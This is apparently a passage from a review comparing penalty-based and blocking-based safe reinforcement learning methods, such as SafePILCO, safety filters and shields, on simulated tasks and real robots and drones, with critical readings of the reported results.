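The closest comparison is the main junction experiment by Polymenakos and colleagues. They trained SafePILCO, which checks every policy before running it, and PILCOPen, which has a fixed penalty weight and runs every policy it finds. Both methods learn a Gaussian process model of the cars, and neither has a backup controller. Each method had 48 training runs of up to 15 episodes, with six combinations of starting distances.

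| | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 20 | SafePILCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed episodes | 720 | 720 | 720 | 526 |
| Collisions | 614 | 32 | 81 | 30 |
| Collisions per 100 executed episodes | 85.3 | 4.4 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Average task cost | 5.06 | 9.87 | 9.96 | 8.89 |

A fixed penalty weight of 10 was slightly safer per episode than SafePILCO, but the gap of 1.3 percentage points is only about one standard error, so it may be luck. SafePILCO did the task better, with a cost about 10% lower. At weight 1 the car mostly ignored the other car, so its cost of 5.06 is roughly that of crossing without waiting. Staying safe added 3.83 to that cost with SafePILCO and 4.81 with a weight of 10.

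Blocking therefore did not make the car safer than the best fixed weight. Its main benefit was avoiding the search for that weight. A designer who did one 15-episode run with each of the three weights would cause about 15 collisions on average, 13 of them at weight 1, compared with 0.6 in a SafePILCO run. Starting with the heaviest weight would cause fewer collisions, but the designer cannot tell in advance which weights are heavy, because that depends on the scale of the reward.

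### Separating the check from the changing weight

SafePILCO uses a different form of penalty from PILCOPen, checks each policy, and changes the penalty's weight. To separate the effects of the last two differences, Polymenakos and colleagues ran a second junction test in which every method used the same bell-shaped penalties. They included an intermediate version that checks each policy and raises the weight after a block, but never lowers it.

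| Method | Starting weight | Executed episodes | Collisions | Average task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 5 | 240 | 36 | 7.54 |
| Fixed weight | 10 | 240 | 0 | 13.31 |
| Check, weight only rises | 5 | 138 | 0 | 14.45 |
| Check, weight rises and falls | 5 | 97 | 1 | 14.51 |
| Check, weight rises and falls | 10 | 138 | 2 | 12.66 |

With a starting weight of 5, adding the check and the rising weight cut collisions from 15% of episodes to none but nearly doubled the task cost. Allowing the weight to fall again, which is meant to recover some of that performance, left the task cost almost unchanged (14.51 against 14.45). One possible reason is that SafePILCO lowers the weight only when a policy passes the check comfortably, and it executed just 97 episodes in this test.

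SafePILCO had a lower task cost with a starting weight of 10 than with a starting weight of 5, which fits the researchers' advice to start fairly high. At a weight of 10, however, the fixed penalty also had no collisions, so there was little left for the check to prevent. The fixed penalty's task cost was only 5% higher than SafePILCO's.

The test supports the claim that SafePILCO is less sensitive to the starting weight. Raising the weight from 5 to 10 cut collisions from 36 to none in the fixed-weight results and increased the task cost by 77%. The same increase changed SafePILCO's collisions by one and its task cost by 13%.

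The experiment cannot separate the effect of the check from the effect of the rising weight. Separating them would require testing a version that raises the weight when the predicted risk is too high but runs the policy anyway. If that version had few collisions, the safety benefit would come mostly from the model's predictions and the weight adjustment rather than from blocking.

The two tests also gave surprisingly different results at a fixed weight of 10, with 32 collisions in 720 episodes in the first and none in 240 in the second. If every episode had an independent 4.4% risk, the chance of no collisions in 240 would be about two in 100,000. Collisions may instead cluster in a few bad training runs. If three of the 48 runs had produced all 32 collisions, a new batch of 16 runs would have a 36% chance of containing no bad runs. The task cost also differs by a third, so the set-up may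 have changed between the tests. Either way, the collision rates in both tables are less precise than one would expect from the number of episodes.

### Heating two rooms and swimming

In the heating task, one room starts at 15°C and has to reach 20°C. The other starts at 20°C and must stay below 20.5°C, but both rooms receive air at the same temperature, so heating the first room quickly overheats the second. Polymenakos and colleagues trained each method ten times.

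SafePILCO and a fixed penalty both prevented every violation. The researchers had tuned the penalty's shape and weight by hand as well as they could. The typical temperature error was 0.95°C with SafePILCO and 1.24°C with the fixed penalty. Plain PILCO, which ignored the limit, had an error of 0.94°C, so enforcing the limit barely reduced SafePILCO's accuracy. The difference between the two safe methods is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with ten runs each.

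The check may have had little to do with this result. When the researchers repeated the heating task in 2020, the check did not block any episodes. If it also blocked none the first time, SafePILCO did better because it based its penalty on predicted probabilities and adjusted the penalty's weight.

The trade-off is clearer for the swimming robot. SafePILCO violated the joint limits in an average of 1.0 out of 10 episodes, and its best return averaged 7.63. With a fixed penalty weight of 10, the averages were 0.3 violating episodes and a best return of 4.80. With a weight of 1, they were 7.4 and 10.63. SafePILCO's violations lasted about three time steps per violating episode, compared with about eight at weight 1.

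SafePILCO thus used the full 10% risk that the designer allowed to increase its return. A designer who used a fixed weight of 10 in 90% of runs and 1 in the rest would also average about one violating episode in ten, but the best return would be only 5.4, lower than SafePILCO's. An intermediate weight such as 3 might have matched SafePILCO, but the researchers did not test one.

### Filters against penalties on a simulated car

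Oh and colleagues compared safety filters with two penalty methods in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to the Safety Gym tasks. In one task, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds.

The two penalty methods were soft actor-critic, with episodes that ended at the first violation, and CPO. The filtered learners also used soft actor-critic, so comparing them with the soft actor-critic penalty method isolates the effect of the filter better than comparing them with CPO does.

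The filter that simulated recoveries allowed no violations on either task, and even the one that used a learned estimate of safety allowed fewer than either penalty method. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and soft actor-critic had the most on the circle task. Soft actor-critic's violations levelled off during training, as one would expect from a method that has to learn from its failures.

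Filtering did not reduce the final return on either task. On the goal task, the filtered learners matched soft actor-critic, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the learner with the recovery filter learned faster than the others and finished with a higher return. The researchers suggest this is because driving faster along the circle earns more reward but makes hitting the wall more likely. The filter removes these crashes, so more of the data come from useful driving. On the goal task, the direct route is often clear, and the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

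### Ten tasks with a learned model

Goodall compared the recovery filter with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (proximal policy optimisation with the ordinary Lagrangian method) on ten tasks, with five seeds each. The filter let some violations through before its Gaussian process was well calibrated, but at the end of training every measured episode with it was safe. The table gives the average returns and, for the two penalty methods, the share of safe episodes.

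| Task | Filter: return | CPO: return | CPO: safe | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 200.0 | 200.0 | 100% | 188.0 | 91.0% |
| Pole balancing, moving cart | 30.7 | 152.0 | 98.0% | 171.0 | 81.1% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | −30.4 | 99.5% | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 32.5 | 100% | 32.9 | 100% |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | 15.3 | 93.9% | 34.2 | 0% |
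| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 90.0% | 33.4 | 14.8% |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | 8.6 | 92.4% | 33.4 | 0% |
| Speed limit, one direction | 23.0 | 22.9 | 97.4% | 22.9 | 0% |
| Speed limit, two directions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 96.9% | 24.1 | 7.3% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% | 624 | 0% |

(The returns of both penalty methods are identical on obstacle tasks 3 and 4, which have different goals, so one of these rows may contain a copying error.)

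PPO-Lagrangian earned far more than the filtered learner on the last three obstacle tasks, but almost always by breaking the limit. In the second obstacle task, the obstacle is directly between the vehicle's starting point in one corner of a square area and its goal in the opposite corner. Hitting the obstacle does not end the episode, so a learner that ignores it still collects the 30 points for reaching the goal. The filtered learner had to go around it. On the third obstacle task, the filtered learner's average return was only 4.7, so it must have missed the goal in most episodes.

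The pole-balancing task with a moving cart gives stronger evidence against the filter. CPO earned about five times as much reward as the filtered learner and was safe in 98% of episodes. Two other filters that were given the exact dynamics also earned little reward, 43.2 and 65.1, so uncertainty in the learned model is probably not the main reason for the low reward. The backup controller returns the cart to rest at the centre, and the filter lets the learned policy act only where this recovery is possible.

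Which method is better therefore depends on the risk limit. If the designer accepts a 5% risk per episode, CPO's measured results meet the limit on seven of the ten tasks, including the one with the moving cart. At 1%, they meet it on only three, including the mountain car, where CPO's negative return shows that it rarely reached the top of the hill.

Goodall's explanation for the violations, that constrained Markov decision processes limit cost only on average, is incomplete. Both penalty methods had a cost limit of 0.01. If each violating step has a cost of 1, a policy that met this limit would violate the safety constraint in at most 1% of episodes. On four tasks PPO-Lagrangian violated it in every episode, so its average cost was at least 100 times the limit. Because training failed to meet the limit, these results are weak evidence of how safe a policy that met it would be.

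In the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in nearly every episode but earned practically the same return as the filtered learner, which never broke it. PPO-Lagrangian may have broken the limit because discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more to the learner, even though arriving earlier hardly changes the reported return.

### How much the penalty settings matter

A weak penalty method may simply have had poor settings. In the simulated city described earlier, Ascari and colleagues tried 16 combinations of cost limit and learning rate for the Lagrangian method, with three runs each. These are the results on the larger map with a cost limit of zero:

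| Learning rate of the weight | Average return | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

Violations fell as the rate rose, but so did the return. The returns in the two middle rows are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the first, which suggests that two of three runs learned to reach the goal in the second row and only one did in the third. If so, the higher rates made the learner more likely to never find the goal, rather than making it drive more carefully.

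None of the 16 combinations did well on both measures. Six solved the task consistently, and the safest of those had 773 violations per run. Ascari and colleagues used it in their main comparison, which gave the 83% reduction reported earlier. If the final Lagrangian runs had a similar number of violations, the shield had about 130 per run, fewer than any of the settings that failed the task.

Fixed penalties did no better on this map. With penalties from 0.1 to 1 per violation, the average return was always zero and violations stayed between 139 and 147 per run. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a learner that has not yet found the goal receives only penalties. Even the smallest penalty apparently discouraged exploration. The same learner solved the task without a penalty.

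On the smaller map, the vehicle has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, which makes stopping near pedestrians unreliable. All the Lagrangian settings solved the task with similar numbers of violations, from 77 to 95 per run. The shield had 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method and 79% fewer than a fixed penalty. Every method learned to reach the goal, so the difference in safety does not come from some of them failing the task.

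Searching for settings also causes violations. The 48 Lagrangian runs on the larger map produced about 26,000 in total, none of which appear in the main comparison. These violations use only computing time in a simulator, but on a physical machine they would far outweigh any difference between the tuned methods. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) likewise reports that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to this learning rate, and that a poor choice often makes training unstable or gives a bad trade-off between safety and return.

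### What the blocking methods were given

Most of these comparisons favour blocking because the blocking methods are given more to start with. Goodall acknowledges that the tests against CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are not directly fair. The filter has a backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to be safe, while the penalty methods start with no knowledge of the system. The two filters that know the exact dynamics have an advantage over Goodall's filter, and Goodall also ran them without disturbances or sensor noise.

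Oh and colleagues trained the backup policy for their filters for 2 million steps in the simulator before the comparison began. They then counted violations over 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, so the preparation was 20 and 13 times as long as the period they counted. The preparation almost certainly included violations, because a learner without a model can hardly discover what is unsafe except by doing it. If the machine and its hazards stay the same, many tasks can share one filter and its preparation, but a filter used for a single task needs just as much preparation.

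The filter that had no violations used the benchmark's own simulator to look up to 100 steps ahead before each action. On a real car, these predictions would have to come from an imperfect model. The paper describes the networks as the same size for every method, but its appendix lists 256 units per layer for soft actor-critic and 64 for CPO. The researchers also tuned the simpler filter's threshold on the test tasks, but ran the benchmark's version of CPO unchanged.

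*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared a projection filter with penalties on a simulated vehicle that had to keep to its lane and a simulated drone that had to fly a loop. The penalty baselines were soft actor-critic with penalty weights of 1 and 1,000. The filter kept every run safe and performed best, but it relies on known dynamics, free of random disturbances, to calculate each safe action. The comparison also doesn't show whether a weight between 1 and 1,000 would have worked.

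In the simulated city, the shield has correct safety rules and perfect sensors for the four neighbouring squares, while the learned policy receives only its own position and whether school is in session. On the smaller map, Ascari and colleagues also tested a shield with the same rules and sensors that checks only the next move. Based on the percentages they report, it had only about 20% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method, compared with 80% fewer for the shield that checks a whole stretch of road. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking longer stretches rather than from the extra information, although the simpler shield's policy also differs because it chooses single moves.

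*Turning Safety into Competence* adds its filter to the competing policies too, so every policy is tested with it. The task is a game between two simulated four-legged robots, each trying to cross the other's line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The policy trained with the filter had the highest win rate of all the methods tested, with 3,900 games for each pairing in the symmetrical version. This is good evidence for training with the filter in place. However, the other policies had never encountered the filter during training, so the result does not show how a penalty would compare if its learner had also trained with the filter.

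The choice of measure can favour penalties instead. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for constrained learning methods, counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. If each violating step costs 1, a policy could spend 24 steps outside the safe set in every episode and still pass. Testing only the final policy also leaves out violations during training, when blocking should help most.

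The junction experiment avoids most of these problems, because both methods learn from the same kind of data and neither has a backup. Blocking also had its smallest safety advantage in this experiment. A fairer test of a filter would give the penalty method the same head start. For instance, Oh and colleagues could train soft actor-critic with a penalty for 2 million steps in the simulator before counting its violations.

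## What has been shown on real machines?

Every SafePILCO experiment described so far ran in a simulator. Polymenakos and colleagues designed the method for physical systems but left trials on them as a challenge for future work. The evidence from real machines therefore comes from other methods, and what it shows depends on where the learning took place.

If a policy learns in a simulator and only the finished version runs on the machine, violations during training waste computing time but damage nothing. The policy may still exceed its limits on the machine, which never behaves exactly like the simulator. If the policy keeps changing between runs on the machine, every intermediate version can do damage. The block-stacking arm learned this way, and penalties did not prevent every collision with the tower. The more recent penalty trials below all used policies trained in simulation.

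### Walking robots that trained in simulation

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a policy on 4,096 simulated copies of Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, using Constraints as Terminations, which reduces future reward after a violation. Training for rough terrain took 20,000 rounds of 24 steps per copy, or about 2 billion steps in total. That equals 455 days of walking at the real robot's rate of 50 decisions per second, but it took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers then copied the finished policy to the robot and did not train it further.

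They limited each joint to a torque of 3 newton-metres and a speed of 16 radians per second, and each foot to a contact force of 50 newtons. For the real robot, they report violation rates only for torque. The table compares two versions of the policy. One earned reward for following the commanded speed and direction, while the other treated this as a further constraint. Each version made 40 attempts per obstacle. "Over limit" is the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded its torque limit.

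| Obstacle | Reward version: success | Reward version: over limit | Constraint version: success | Constraint version: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform, 24 cm high | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The constraint version succeeded more often but spent over three times as long above the torque limit. On the sideways stairs, the reward version may look safe partly because the robot often did not attempt the climb. That cannot explain the result on the forward stairs, where both versions nearly always succeeded and the constraint version still spent about six times as long over the limit.

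A third version also had to keep its flat-ground walking style on the obstacles, which meant holding its body level. It succeeded in only 34.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 3.7% of the time. A robot cannot climb a platform without tilting, so this badly chosen constraint made the robot less capable and less safe.

These trials took place in a laboratory, on a course the researchers already knew. External cameras tracked the robot's position, and the software looked up the height of the surrounding ground.

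In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained policies for seven simulated robots under 11 constraints, then ran the finished policies outdoors on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. Their algorithm adds a penalty that rises steeply as the average value of a constrained quantity approaches its limit. Raibo climbed slippery slopes of about 32° at 1 m/s.

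In about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo, the average costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all well within the budget of 0.025. In simulation they were 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001, so only the torque cost was higher on the real robot. The researchers checked only these three constraints outdoors because the sensors could observe them directly. The data do not show whether the robot met the other eight, such as not hitting the ground with its body.

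Kim and colleagues' percentages are not comparable with those for Solo-12. Their cost is the share of the 12 joints outside the permitted range, averaged over time, whereas for Solo-12 a moment counts as a violation if any joint is over the limit. A torque cost of 0.002 could mean that all 12 joints exceeded their limits together in 0.2% of time steps, or that a single joint did so in 2.4%.

Kim and colleagues state that safe exploration is not important when a robot trains in simulation. This is true of the limits the designer has thought of, but a further trial with Solo-12 exposed one that nobody had anticipated.

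In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to move using its own depth camera. In 20 attempts at each obstacle, it climbed a 40 cm step 85% of the time, leapt a 35 cm gap 70% of the time and crawled under an obstacle 20 cm above the ground every time. They measured constraint violations only in simulation. On the real robot, the policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which seems to have damaged them. Neither the simulator nor the constraints included a battery limit. A safety check or filter would also have missed this danger, because it enforces only the limits it is given.

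### Fitting a gear with limited force

In 2026, Ding and colleagues tested their augmented Lagrangian method on a real robot arm that had to push a gear onto a shaft and turn it until the teeth engaged. Training in simulation allowed a contact force above 15 newtons in at most 0.2% of time steps. The trained policies then ran on the arm without further learning.

The method roughly halved the peak force in successful trials, from an average of 53.4 newtons with ordinary PPO to 28.7 with the basic version and 21.5 with the momentum version. A typical successful trial still exceeded the 15-newton limit. A short spike could fit within the budget, since 0.2% of an 11-second trial is about 0.02 seconds, but Ding and colleagues do not report how long the force stayed above the limit.

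The force figures leave out failed trials, in which a misaligned gear might press hardest. In 20 tests, the constrained policy succeeded 80% of the time and ordinary PPO 30%, so PPO's average peak force may come from only six trials. When the researchers moved the shaft outside the area covered in training, the constrained policy still succeeded about 80% of the time and PPO never did. In these tests, limiting the force did not make the arm worse at its task and may have made it better. The researchers warn that results on the arm depend heavily on an accurate simulator, since the policy does not adapt after training.

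### Blocking while the machine learns

Pecka and colleagues did part of the learning on a real tracked rescue robot. After it had learned in simulation to cross a pallet, they ran two more rounds on the physical robot, with ten policies in each. Every policy first had to pass the cautious simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds, so the physical robot spent only about 10 minutes learning.

The average reward, based on distance travelled, was 0.80 in the simulator. It fell to 0.73 in the first round on the robot and rose to 0.85 in the second. The simulator had overestimated performance, and 20 real runs were enough to correct for that.

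Pecka and colleagues describe the learning process as safe. If none of the 20 runs contained a violation, the 95% upper bound on the average risk of a violation per run is 14%, so the runs are limited evidence that the simulator was conservative enough. They do not report how many policies the simulator rejected. If 60% of the policies drawn were safe in the simulator, for example, finding ten safe ones would have taken about 17 draws, and seven would have been blocked.

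In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran all the learning on a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They used the SafeOpt algorithm to tune two settings that determined how strongly the drone corrected errors in position and speed. The drone had to move 1 m sideways within 5 seconds. SafeOpt could choose from 10,000 combinations of settings, and the researchers deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash.

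The drone made 30 test flights, totalling 150 seconds, and none fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best settings without regard to safety, would have started with a combination that made the drone unstable. SafeOpt selects only from settings it already considers safe, so there are no blocked episodes to count.

In this experiment, "safe" meant only that the drone performed the manoeuvre well enough, regardless of which states it entered. (The printed formula requires a cost 5% lower than the initial controller's, which the initial controller itself would fail. The explanation beside it implies that the threshold should be slightly easier to meet than that controller's own performance.) The same researchers later had a crash after defining safety only as following the target closely, which shows how such a threshold can miss a danger.

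### A penalty in training and a filter in flight

Designers can train a policy with a penalty and keep a filter on the machine. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did this with a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone. They used a predictive filter that changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible.

They trained the policy in simulation with the filter on and a penalty on the filter's corrections. Before each simulated episode, they tested whether the filter could find a safe plan from the starting state, and drew a new starting state if it could not. This works like a safety check before an episode, except that it rejects starting states instead of policies.

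The real drone had to fly a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. The path went slightly beyond the permitted area, so a policy that followed it exactly would have broken the limits. The filter was active on every test flight, even for policies trained without it. Out of a possible 375, the average return was 264 for a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, 312 for one trained with a penalty for violations, and 316 for the best one trained with the filter. Training with the filter was clearly better than ignoring the limits, but only slightly better than using an ordinary penalty. That 4-point difference could be luck, since each policy flew five times and the best filter-trained policy was chosen from three correction weights.

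The researchers do not report violations or overrides for the real flights. In the simulated training, the share of steps outside the limits was 48% without a penalty, 14% with a penalty on violations, and between 3% and 12% with the filter. Some violations still occurred with the filter because the researchers had added noise and had softened the limits so that the filter would always find a solution. A drone that learned during real flights with this filter might therefore still break its limits fairly often.

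The filter also needed a model, which the researchers fitted to flights without a filter. The model's largest prediction error was 0.127, in the combined units of the state. Because the data contained many outliers, they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. The filter's guarantee does not hold for larger errors.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024), which also includes flights with a Crazyflie, compares adding the filter after training with using it throughout. It recommends adding the filter afterwards for efficient training, because training with it usually takes longer, and using it throughout for safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training with the filter needed fewer steps, but fewer steps can still take more time. In their main simulation, the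 full method took 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, but each step took five times as long, so training took about twice as long. On a real drone, the control rate fixes the length of a step, so the method that needs fewer steps finishes sooner.

Combining a safety filter with penalties does not remove the need for the filter. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, one policy trained with the filter had a return of 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off. Making the penalty for filter corrections ten times heavier removed this gap, but the policy still broke the safety limits without the filter.

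A filter can also handle several machines at once. In *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023), six real Crazyflie drones flew with a learned policy and a filter. The filter treated each drone, about 9 cm across, as a circle with a radius of 10 cm to allow for air disturbances and add a safety margin.

### What decides the choice in practice

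The case for relying on a penalty is strongest when a good simulator is available. Solo-12 needed the equivalent of 455 days of practice, more than a physical robot could provide, and its violations in simulation harmed nothing. Without a simulator, the robot has to learn from minutes of real experience, and each run needs protection. A conservative simulator can provide some of that protection even if it predicts performance poorly, as one did for the rescue robot.

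Learning from so few runs limits how complex the controller can be. SafeOpt tuned two settings on the drone and Pecka and colleagues' policy had six, while the walking robots used large neural networks. The number of state variables matters too. The Crazyflie's filter tracked six in the real flights and SafePILCO's largest task had eight, whereas Solo-12's policy receives 24 joint positions and velocities and 143 ground heights. SafePILCO's model also assumes that the system changes smoothly from state to state, which poorly describes a foot striking the ground. For walking robots, a penalty in simulation is currently the more practical option.

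Filters need a safe fallback at every moment, so they suit some machines better than others. A drone can hover if it has enough room and battery charge, but a robot halfway across a gap cannot stop and wait. The rescue robot, whose policies were checked before each run, could wait in front of its pallet. SafeOpt requires a safe starting point, but this need not be a good controller. The drone's initial settings performed poorly but kept it stable.

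How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on the harm a single failure can do. Solo-12 can exceed its torque limit for a fraction of a second and keep walking, so a low rate of torque violations may be good enough. A crash, however, could break its 3D-printed shell or exposed electronics. If one violation can destroy the machine or injure someone, a penalty alone is hard to justify.

Some filters are too slow to use on fast machines. Solo-12's policy has 20 milliseconds for each decision and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' main simulation, the filter added about 9 milliseconds per step on the researchers' computer. That would fit within Solo-12's limit, but Goodall's recovery filter took 1.7 seconds in one test, which would be too long.

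Building controllers have far more time between decisions. The simulated heating controller made one every 15 minutes, and in most buildings it could fall back on an ordinary thermostat. Blocking would therefore be easy, but a room half a degree too warm does little harm, so a penalty may be enough.
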